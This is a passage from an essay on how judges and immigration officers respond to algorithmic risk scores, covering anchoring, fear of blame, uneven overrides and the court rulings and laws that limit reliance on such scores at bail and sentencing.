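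The score was also less alarming than he made it sound. Zilly was rated high risk for violence but medium risk for reoffending in general, so "high" for violence must have started at a lower probability than "high" for general reoffending, as with the Dutch tools. In Broward County, ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so within two years.

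### The pull of a number

Anchoring is any change in a judge's estimate beyond what the evidence justifies, which makes it hard to tell apart from learning. If a judge raises a risk estimate from 20% to 35% after seeing a score that corresponds to 53%, this could be a sensible response to new evidence. The clearest way to detect anchoring is to look at how judges respond to numbers that are wrong.

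Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines, which give judges a recommended sentence based on the offence and the defendant's record. According to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), they used cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation, and found that the mistaken recommendations still affected sentences, whether they were too high or too low. An arithmetic error contains no information about the defendant, so the judges must have been responding to the number itself. They may have done so out of respect for the guidelines rather than through anchoring, but in either case defendants served extra time when the recommendation was too high. A software fault like the one in the Dutch OXREC tool could presumably affect sentences in the same way.

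Judges probably rely more on a score when they have little time to look at anything else. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, where a bail hearing typically took about five minutes. One judge said that if he had just run into court without preparing, he would open the file and jump to the number. Another found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If judges generally do this, the harshest scores will be among those that influence them most.

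### More attention to risk

Even a perfectly accurate score could make a decision worse if it led the judge to neglect everything else. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether scores change people's priorities as well as their predictions. They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated government decisions online, some of them about bail. Participants gave risk more weight when they saw a risk assessment, in a way that could widen racial disparities. Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* adds that people may not notice this shift.

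The participants were not judges and had no training in weighing other considerations against risk, so the effect could be weaker in court. But the defendants were imaginary, so the participants did not change their decisions out of fear that being blamed for a defendant's crime would hurt their careers.

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a fictional case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge randomly received one of four versions, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively affluent or relatively poor and whether the file included risk assessment information. The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one.

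Information alone can't easily explain this result. Giving two defendants the same score should make them look more alike to the judge. If judges had initially thought the poor defendant riskier, the score should have helped him compared with the affluent one, but it did the opposite. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a person seem both less to blame for a past crime and more likely to commit another. A judge thinking mainly about blame may treat poverty as a reason for leniency, whereas a judge whom the score has prompted to think about risk may treat it as a reason for prison.

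The study used one written case, with about 85 judges for each version if the groups were equal, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact pattern. But it suggests that a harsh score can make a defendant's unemployment look worse to a sentencing judge, who may have learned nothing new about it.

### Who gets the blame?

Kentucky's 2011 law allows a cleaner test because it added a recommendation of no cash bail to risk categories judges could already see. The recommendation applied to defendants rated low or moderate. Using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, Albright compared how decisions changed for those defendants and for defendants rated high.

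Judges decided not to require money about 50% more often for the low and moderate groups. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk categories, which the law also required them to consider. Albright estimates that judges were already using the categories in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation itself made these decisions 30% to 40% more common in cases near the boundary between moderate and high. She also found that the share released without a demand for money rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though the label "low" would have given judges no new information about them.

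The recommendation had a large effect even though judges could override it by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk", to a pretrial officer on the phone. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could deflect blame by pointing out that the legislature had recommended release.

Her model makes this precise. Suppose that a demand for cash bail leads to jail with probability *q*, and that jailing someone costs the judge *J* in criticism. If the judge releases the defendant without bail, there is a probability *p* of misconduct, which costs the judge *B* in blame. Misconduct after the judge has demanded bail costs the judge nothing, because the harsh decision then looks justified. A judge who cares only about reputation will demand bail when *qJ* is less than *pB*, or

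*p* > *qJ*/*B*

Suppose *q* is one half, *J* is 1 and *B* is 2. The judge demands bail when the chance of misconduct is above 25%. If a recommendation of release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 50%. If a recommendation of bail doubles the blame, the threshold falls to 12.5%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct without bail if there were no recommendation, but would demand bail if the recommendation were harsh, even though the judge's estimate of the risk had not changed. The harm to the defendant and to any victim should determine the threshold, and that would not have changed either.

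Albright's results fit this model but don't prove it, since some judges may have sincerely treated the new law as the legislature's view of how bail should work. The Kentucky data also cover only lenient recommendations. For harsh ones, she offers anecdotes, including one about a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

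### Does it work in the harsh direction?

The Utah experiment is a more direct test. Judges released people for whom the PSA recommended stricter treatment about as often with the PSA report as without it, so the harsh recommendations don't seem to have made them less willing to release people. But the judges were working from a file, presumably with no audience, so they may have worried less about blame than they would in open court.

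Elections make judges more aware of the blame they could face. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. It followed them quarter by quarter, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

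Fear of blame is the obvious explanation for why judges followed the tool more closely before an election. Defendants don't become more dangerous because the judge is on the ballot next month, and the judges probably hadn't come to appreciate the tool's accuracy, since they followed it less closely once the election was over. Following the tool more closely could still have improved their decisions, because Angelova and colleagues had found in their earlier study that most judges chose less well than the tool. But the rate of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so the additional detentions don't seem to have improved safety much.

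### When officers almost never override

The extreme case comes from immigration detention, where officers rather than judges make the decisions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports non-citizens, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. Like a bail judge, an ICE officer considers whether someone is likely to abscond or is a danger to others.

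Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it did this to match an executive order by President Trump that called for an end to "catch and release".

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions immediately before and after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten, but officers followed that advice only slightly less often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to order release against the recommendation.

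The earlier overrides were just as lopsided. Hausman found that while the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time, but they "virtually never" overrode a recommendation to detain. They clearly didn't trust the tool in general, because they often ignored it when it was more lenient than they wanted to be. He suggests the pattern may reflect the officers' lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors and judges don't.

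Government auditors later found that in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 people out of 339,478, or about 3%, against a detention recommendation, according to HSToday, a security news site. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and judged that 190 lacked sufficient written justification. Asking officers to explain their decisions is reasonable, but if auditors check the paperwork only for releases, an officer who wants to avoid scrutiny will detain.

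Hausman warns that ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time, so he can't say how much of the effect came from removing the recommendation. His main point is that ICE made detention more common by editing software, without announcing a new policy. A judge who receives harsher recommendations than last year should find out whether the increase comes from a change in the defendants or an edit to the grid.

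### Judges who ignore the score

Many judges pay little attention to their risk tools. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 officials in Pennsylvania, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020 after a decade of work. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it things like "useless" and "a non-thing". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. The state sentencing commission's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

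The tool's design explains much of this. After years of public criticism, the commission had stopped showing judges the score or where the defendant ranked. Judges saw only the words "Additional Information" if the defendant was rated low or high, and "NA" for everyone in between. The first message was a suggestion to order a background report, which could take 60 days. One judge said he would not keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Judges had little reason to respond because they had no number to anchor on and no recommended sentence to justify their decisions. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most.

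Even a tool that changes decisions may not do so for long. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky and found that the 2011 law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that they gradually returned to their old habits. In the first months, releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points. The Intercept (2020), which interviewed Stevenson for its article, reported that more than half of that rise had disappeared by early 2016. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that the effect faded even faster in a large Texas county, where a new tool reduced pretrial detention by 8.5% but for no more than two months.

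The drift is hard to explain if judges follow recommendations because doing so protects them from blame. Kentucky's law was still in force in 2016, so judges could still have pointed to it if something went wrong. Perhaps they found that it protected them little, or perhaps they had followed the recommendation at first because court administrators were promoting it. Both examples of drift involve tools that initially made judges more lenient, so we can't assume that harsh recommendations lose their influence as quickly. ICE officers were still following harsh recommendations years later.

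Other judges use the score when it suits them. Esthappan watched bail hearings that opened with a standard statement that a "statistically validated" tool guided the decisions. When judges wanted to depart from a score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case. One judge admitted citing a low score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted in jail.

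Selective use of risk scores can be reasonable. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old man with a high score who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Pretrial officers recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, but she rejected the recommendation because the score came from a long criminal history. On another day she jailed a man with a low score because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine. Both decisions are defensible, but a judge who accepts scores only when they confirm what she already thinks gets no information from them.

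### Unequal leniency

Judges can also create a racial gap that isn't in the scores if they override harsh recommendations more often for one group than another. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same score, the score is equally accurate for both groups, and the local grid recommends detention for all 200. If judges override the recommendation for 60 of the white defendants but only 40 of the Black defendants, 40 white people and 60 Black people go to jail.

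The same thing can happen when the recommendation is lenient. Suppose judges release 35 of the 100 white defendants and 30 of the 100 Black defendants without money bail. The legislature then recommends release without money bail for everyone, and the numbers rise to 60 and 45. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 5 defendants to 15.

Something like this may have happened in Kentucky. Pruss cites a 2019 study by Albright in which judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities in release. (She also cites research showing that Virginia judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.) However, Stevenson found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in Kentucky. The two studies may differ because they covered different outcomes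 or periods, so it is uncertain whether the reform widened the gap there. The arithmetic still applies wherever judges are more willing to make exceptions for one group.

This is hard for any one judge to notice. Each override may have a sensible reason, such as a steady job or a supportive family, but the judge may look harder for such reasons when the defendant seems familiar. People can see the pattern only by comparing overrides by race among defendants with the same score.

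### The risk of releasing someone against a high score

Suppose a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score, and the defendant is then arrested for a serious assault. Critics can point to the score in the file instead of having to argue that the judge should have seen the danger. If the judge had followed the score and jailed the defendant, nobody would have known whether that was a mistake.

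Esthappan found that judges risk political backlash when they release someone against a score and the person is arrested again or misses court, but face no such risk when they are harsher than the score. Judges know this, and in one county he studied they had a rule named after the local newspaper, which one of them explained as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". So a low score gives judges some protection if they are lenient without making it risky to be harsh, while a high score protects judges who are harsh and makes leniency riskier.

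Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so fear of blame doesn't outweigh every other consideration. It probably affects judges most in close cases, when an election is near or the charge is one that reporters would notice.

A judge who planned to release someone but hesitates after seeing a high score should work out what has changed. If the score drew attention to two missed hearings that the judge had overlooked, the hesitation is about the defendant and may well be right. If the judge still thinks the risk is as low as before and mainly fears bad press if the release goes wrong, the judge would be jailing the defendant to avoid criticism.

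## How far does the law let a judge rely on a score or set it aside?

A judge who thinks a harsh score is wrong is usually free to set it aside, since very few laws require judges to follow a score. Defendants do not appeal against leniency, so American courts have mostly dealt with complaints that a judge gave a harsh score too much weight. The resulting rules limit how far a judge may rely on a score.

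### Eric Loomis's appeal

The best-known decision on sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The plea deal allowed the judge to take the other three charges into account.

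The background report for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment with high scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violence. The report also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, and imposed a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

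Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because the formula was secret, the score relied on group data and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments.

Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, and the court thought a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both sexes. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether that constitutional guarantee allows a tool that takes sex into account.

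The argument about groups had more success. Bradley accepted that letting a score decide the sentence could be a due process problem, because a defendant has a right to an individual sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department gives the example of someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has often failed on supervision. That person will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

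The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether the defendant can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and include cautions that the company has kept its method secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they disproportionately rate minority defendants as high risk. The other cautions were that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on a Wisconsin population and that its makers had intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

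These limits are hard to apply. If a judge decides that a defendant can't live safely in the community, the alternative is usually prison, so a judge who uses the score for the permitted purpose can easily end up using it for the forbidden one. Loomis's own judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge later said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge's account may be true, but it is open to the same doubt as Judge Babler's account of Paul Zilly's sentence. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court had failed to protect due process.

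Two of the justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court had refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers.

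The decision helps a judge who wants to be more lenient than the score suggests. Wisconsin judges must explain any sentence, but they need no special justification for giving COMPAS little weight. Bradley quotes an earlier ruling that a court may rely on some parts of the assessment and reject others.

### Can a score change the length of a sentence?

Indiana's Supreme Court had been more enthusiastic six years earlier, in *Malenchik v. State* (Dickson, 2010). Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41, which is high risk, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a tool that covers factors including criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes. A second questionnaire indicated a high probability of drug or alcohol dependence. The judge mentioned both results when he sentenced Malenchik to six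 years, two of them suspended, which meant he would spend those two on probation if he kept to its conditions.

Justice Brent Dickson wrote that a score should not determine the length of a sentence, and that it is neither an aggravating circumstance (a fact that counts towards a harsher sentence) nor a mitigating one (a fact that counts towards a milder sentence). One reason is that the officer who fills in the LSI-R must judge matters such as the offender's family life, and the sentencing judge may see the same evidence differently. The tool's manual also states that its designers never meant it to help establish a just penalty.

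A judge may still use the score to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, which treatment to order and what conditions of probation to set. Dickson encouraged judges to do this and let them decide how much weight to give the score. He upheld Malenchik's sentence because the trial judge had reasons for it that didn't depend on the score, such as Malenchik's long criminal record and two earlier attempts to revoke his probation.

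Even if a score affects only how someone serves a sentence, and not the sentence's length, it can still affect how long they spend in prison. Suppose two people each get six years, and the judge suspends four years for the one with a low score but only two for the one with a high score. The first faces two years in prison and the second four, before any reduction for good behaviour.

The rule also applies to low scores. In *J.S. v. State* (Dickson, 2010), which the court decided on the same day as *Malenchik*, a man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a mitigating circumstance. Under *Malenchik*, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance, though a defendant can cite one when asking for a suspended sentence. An Indiana judge who wants to impose a short sentence on someone with a high score therefore has no legal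 presumption to overcome, but the facts behind the score, such as a long record, may be aggravating in their own right.

Some legislatures require judges to look at risk assessment results. Bradley lists Kentucky among the states that do so at sentencing, and Washington requires judges to consider a risk report if one is available. These laws don't require judges to agree with the score. Whether a high risk of reoffending should lengthen a sentence at all is a separate moral question.

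### What can the defendant see?

The COMPAS formula is a trade secret withheld from defendants, so Loomis compared his case to earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that the defence never saw. In one of these, *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on undisclosed information, and the US Supreme Court set the sentence aside.

Bradley thought the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests and had returned to custody at least five times while on parole. He could correct a wrong answer and argue that other evidence made the score misleading, but he could not find out how much each answer counted.

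Access to the answers would expose a clerical error, but not a mistake in the formula or a software fault like the one in the Dutch OXREC tool. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, said the court didn't know which population the company had compared Loomis with, or even which state those people came from.

In *State v. Walls*, decided by the Kansas Court of Appeals in 2017, John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, for which the normal sentence was probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk. Kansas law let a judge place someone like him in a community corrections programme only if the tool rated the person moderate risk or above. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the full assessment but got only the cover page, which gave scores for broad categories but not the answers behind them.

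The trial judge refused to order more, reasoning that the law covered "diagnostic" reports and only a medical professional could make a diagnosis. The appeal court disagreed and sent the case back for a new sentencing. It held that both the statute and due process entitled the defence to the questions, the answers and the points for each one. The judge could not have chosen that programme without a rating of moderate or above, so Walls needed a real opportunity to show that the score was wrong.

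But the Kansas Court of Appeals excluded proprietary material from its order because the defence hadn't asked for any, so neither court required a company to reveal a secret formula. The Kansas decision was also unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent. Idaho's legislature addressed the question more directly in 2019, when it barred the makers and users of pretrial tools from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

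When the formula is hidden, the defence can still check every input, correct any mistakes and ask for a new score. It can call an expert, as Loomis did, and ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local people like the defendant. Dickson confirms that a defendant may challenge how an officer carried out the assessment and how useful it is in their case. The defence can also ask the court to let an independent expert examine the formula under a confidentiality order, which is common when companies sue each other over trade secrets. If the company refuses and the judge can't find out what drives a harsh score, the judge has a good reason to give the score less weight.

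### What the state must prove to detain someone

The rules for bail are stricter because the defendant has not been convicted. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a federal law that allowed judges to hold people before trial because they were dangerous. The court rejected the argument that this was punishment without trial, but stressed the law's limits. The law applied only to serious charges. The defendant had a lawyer and could testify and cross-examine witnesses, and the judge had to give written reasons. The government also had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people.

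This standard of proof is more demanding than "more likely than not", which decides most civil cases, and less demanding than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The government has to prove to this standard that a curfew, an ankle monitor or an order to stay away from the victim would not be enough, which a score rarely shows.

California's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for state judges. Under *In re Humphrey* (Cuéllar, 2021), a judge who wants to detain someone must first find clear and convincing evidence that nothing short of detention would be enough. The rule applies even when the charge is violent. In *Yedinak v. Superior Court*, the defendant was charged with a violent felony against his son, and the appeal court ordered a new hearing because the judge had not made the required individual assessment.

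### A maximum score and a hamburger

The California Supreme Court went further on 30 April 2026, in *In re Kowalczyk* (Guerrero, 2026). Gerald Kowalczyk had tried to buy a hamburger with six credit cards, at least three of which other people had lost. Prosecutors charged him with felony identity theft and vandalism, along with two misdemeanours, and the judge set bail at $75,000. When Kowalczyk asked for release or lower bail, the judge denied him bail.

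The judge was understandably worried, because Kowalczyk had 64 earlier convictions and had failed to comply with supervision while on release. According to an earlier appeal court opinion in *In re Kowalczyk*, he also had the maximum score of 14 on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, the tool whose users Riley interviewed. The judge thought that so many property crimes were a danger to the public, but did not fear for the safety of the victims of the charged offences.

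Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that the judge was wrong to deny bail without making the findings the state constitution requires. Outside capital cases, a California judge can refuse bail in only two categories of felony case. In the first, the charge involves violence or sexual assault, and there is clear and convincing evidence of a "substantial likelihood" that releasing the defendant would result in great bodily harm to others. In the second, the defendant has threatened someone with great bodily harm and is substantially likely to carry out the threat. Both also require strong evidence that the defendant committed the charged offence. A judge therefore can't refuse bail just because a high score predicts that the defendant will steal again, however accurate the prediction is.

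Guerrero also describes an earlier defendant, White, who had no criminal record but was accused of helping a friend attempt a felony sexual assault. The court upheld his detention, although most tools that rely on past convictions would probably have given him a low score. Kowalczyk had the maximum score, yet he had a right to bail unless the judge could make findings that his charges hardly suggested. The legal test concerned serious violence, and his score was mostly evidence of other things.

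Judges also may not get around the rule by setting bail that the defendant can't pay. In Guerrero, the court held that, in general, bail must be reasonably attainable for the particular defendant. Paying it may still be inconvenient, and the judge doesn't have to accept an unsupported claim of poverty. The court left open some unusual cases, such as a wealthy defendant who is a serious flight risk but doesn't qualify for detention.

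A high score can still matter for the conditions of release. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's summary of the case, Justice Groban and two colleagues emphasised in a separate opinion that judges may impose conditions to protect the public and prevent flight even when they can't order detention. A judge who disagrees with a score of 14 for someone like Kowalczyk is therefore usually deciding how closely to supervise him rather than whether to detain him.

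Judges may not all follow the decision. Davis Vanguard (2026), a local news outlet, reported that San Francisco's public defender had begun sending interns to watch bail hearings. A manager in that office described a judge who set bail at $100 for a homeless client with no money because the client had recently been begging. An appeal court overturned the order. She also said that some judges were classing offences as violent to avoid releasing people. This is one side's account, but the rule does have a weakness here, since a judge who can't use a score to justify detention may look for another justification.

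### Can a group rate be clear and convincing evidence?

If the charge does qualify for detention and the prosecutor's only evidence of danger is a top score with a violence flag, the judge must decide whether that is clear and convincing evidence. In New Mexico, 7% of released defendants with both the top score and the flag were charged with a new violent felony before trial.

Whether 7% is enough depends on what the evidence must establish. If the judge must be highly confident that this defendant will hurt someone, 7% is far too low, and no existing score would be high enough. California's constitution instead requires the judge to be highly confident that there is a substantial *likelihood* of harm. A large study can support high confidence that a likelihood is small. If 70 of 1,000 similar defendants faced a new violent charge, the usual margin of error would put the underlying rate between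 roughly 5.4% and 8.6%. That would be very strong evidence that the risk is about 7%, but the judge would still have to decide whether 7% is "substantial", because the constitution gives no percentage.

A defendant may also object that evidence about 1,000 strangers isn't evidence about him. This objection has some force. Suppose 1,000 people attended a concert and 950 of them climbed over the fence without paying. If we pick one person at random, there is a 95% chance that he didn't pay, but most of us would be reluctant to convict him on that basis. He may be one of the 50 who paid, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes him from them.

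But every prediction, including the judge's own, uses group rates. A judge who thinks a defendant will miss court because he missed his last two hearings is relying on a belief about people who miss hearings. A threat is evidence of danger because people who make threats like that are more likely to attack someone. The concert example is also about a past event, for which there could be a witness or a ticket stub, while there can be no witness to what a defendant will do next month. If we rejected all evidence about other people, we would have to reject every forecast, and therefore any detention on grounds of danger.

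I think the reply refutes the claim that a score is worthless because it is based on group data, but it doesn't show that a score is enough by itself.

A defendant can deny making a threat or prove that he was in hospital on the day of a hearing, but he can't contest what 1,000 strangers did. The judge also usually knows things about him that the score leaves out, and ignoring them makes the prediction about a wider group than necessary. An individual assessment can start from the group rate, as long as the judge then considers how this defendant differs from the rest of the group and whether milder conditions would work.

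### When a recommendation counts as evidence

New Jersey gives a harsh recommendation more legal force than most states do. It nearly abolished cash bail in 2017 and adopted the PSA together with a Decision Making Framework. The law presumes release for most defendants, but under a court rule, a judge could treat a recommendation against release as *prima facie* evidence for detention, which is enough to overcome the presumption unless it is rebutted.

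New Jersey's framework recommended against release for some charges whatever the defendant's scores were. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the state's Supreme Court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can't justify detention by itself, except for the few very serious charges where the law already presumes detention. Judges have to consider all the circumstances. They can release someone against a recommendation, but when they depart from one in setting the terms of release, the law requires them to explain why in the release order.

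Kentucky's bail law requires less of judges. They must consider the risk assessment, but the 2011 law doesn't recommend against releasing people rated high risk, so a judge who releases one doesn't have to explain departing from such a recommendation.

### Canada and the European Union

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a challenge to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The prison service had known about this concern for years but had not done the research to resolve it.

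In Ewert v. Canada, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, because it used risk tools without checking whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court did not find that the tools were biased against Indigenous people, ban their use or find a breach of Ewert's constitutional rights. The case concerned prison officials, not sentencing judges, but the reasoning is useful to any judge who is given a harsh score for a defendant. If nobody has checked whether a tool works for people like the defendant, the agency that relies on it should have to check, and the defendant shouldn't have to prove that it fails.

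The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and apply the law, or help law enforcement authorities assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them properly, which includes being able to understand their limits and to disregard or reverse their output. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The Dutch probation officers' training podcast encouraged this tendency.

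The Act bans using an AI system to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, for instance on where someone lives or was born. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act treats those systems as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed the duties for them, including human oversight, until December 2027. Some simple point scales may not count as AI under the Act, because its definition requires a system to be able to infer its outputs and excludes rules written entirely by people.

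### Louisiana removes the override

Louisiana law doesn't let anyone set aside a risk score when deciding who can go before the parole board. Under a new law that ProPublica reported on in 2025, prisoners get a hearing only if a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Re-entry) rates them low risk. The tool relies on facts from before prison, such as work history and age at first arrest, so a prisoner can't improve the score by taking classes or behaving well.

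One of the people it excluded was Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old serving a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He was nearly blind and used a wheelchair. He had learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. He had a parole hearing coming up, but TIGER rated him a moderate risk, and prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible.

This parole rule doesn't bind judges in bail or sentencing, but it gives a score the decisive role that Wisconsin's court refused to give COMPAS. Alexander was nearly blind and in a wheelchair, which is about as close to Meehl's broken leg as a real case is likely to get. The board might have considered his case and still refused him parole, but the new law barred it from considering whether he was as likely to reoffend as other people with his score.

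## Does a high risk of reoffending justify a longer sentence?

A sentencing judge can accept that a harsh score is accurate and still doubt that it justifies a longer sentence. Unlike a bail decision, a sentence has several purposes. It should reflect what the offender deserves, discourage other people from committing the same crime, help the offender to change, and protect the public by locking up dangerous people (incapacitation). A risk score is evidence only about the need for incapacitation. A 50% chance of reoffending doesn't show how bad the crime was, whether a long sentence would deter anybody else, or whether drug treatment would work.

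Suppose Adam and Ben break into a shop together and play equal parts. The usual sentence is two years. A well-tested tool gives Adam a 20% chance of reoffending and Ben a 50% chance. People who agree about all of these facts can still disagree about the sentences, as these invented examples show:

| View of risk | Adam | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Only desert matters | 2 years | 2 years |
| Risk matters within limits set by desert | 18 months | 30 months |
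| Low risk can reduce a sentence, but high risk can't increase it | probation | 2 years |
| Protecting the public can justify extra time | 2 years | 5 years |

### Desert and public safety

The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch is the best-known defender of sentencing people according to what they deserve. On his view, Ben committed the same crime as Adam and deserves the same punishment. Extra time would punish Ben for a crime he has not committed and, by the tool's estimate, has an even chance of never committing.

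Sonja Starr, a law professor, objected in 2014 that many tools count circumstances that are not wrongdoing, such as unemployment. If those circumstances push Ben into a higher risk category and the judge adds a year to his sentence, he is serving part of that year for being poor. This objection would apply even if unemployment predicted crime very well.

Nobody can show that a burglary deserves exactly two years rather than twenty months, which is a difficulty for the desert view. The criminologist Norval Morris proposed that desert sets only upper and lower limits, and that judges can consider other purposes when choosing a sentence between them. The *Model Penal Code: Sentencing*, a model law that the American Law Institute approved in 2017, follows this approach. It requires sentences to be proportionate to the gravity of the offence and the offender's blameworthiness, and allows courts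 to pursue incapacitation and rehabilitation only within those bounds. The psychologists John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem have also defended a role for risk within limits set by blame, as long as judges keep risk and blame separate. How much this protects Ben depends on the width of the range. A high score can add at most one year to his sentence if the range is 18 to 30 months, but up to nine years if the range is one to ten years.

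Others would let judges use risk to reduce a sentence but not to increase it. A judge who thinks harsh mistakes are worse than lenient ones can use the tool to help Adam and ignore it for Ben. The National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges, took a related position in 2011 guidance by Pamela Casey and colleagues. It said judges should use risk information to plan how to supervise offenders and reduce their risk, but shouldn't treat it as an aggravating or mitigating factor when deciding how severe the punishment should be. Indiana's Supreme Court had made much the same distinction in Malenchik's case.

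Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, argued in 2011 that prevention should be the primary goal of sentencing. Ben no longer has the presumption of innocence that protects a defendant at a bail hearing, and the people he might harm have interests too. A court that releases him after two years, knowing that his risk of reoffending is high, exposes them to that risk.

The strength of this argument depends partly on how much crime an extra year in prison prevents. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that 33% to 40% of people convicted of nonviolent felonies in Virginia faced a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 12% to 16% had a new felony conviction. If we spread these evenly over the three years, holding 100 such people for one more year would prevent about twelve of them from being charged with a new felony and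 four or five from being convicted of one. The numbers would be higher for a high-risk group, and some crimes never lead to a charge. But for most of the 100, the extra year in prison would not prevent any felony that the authorities would have recorded.

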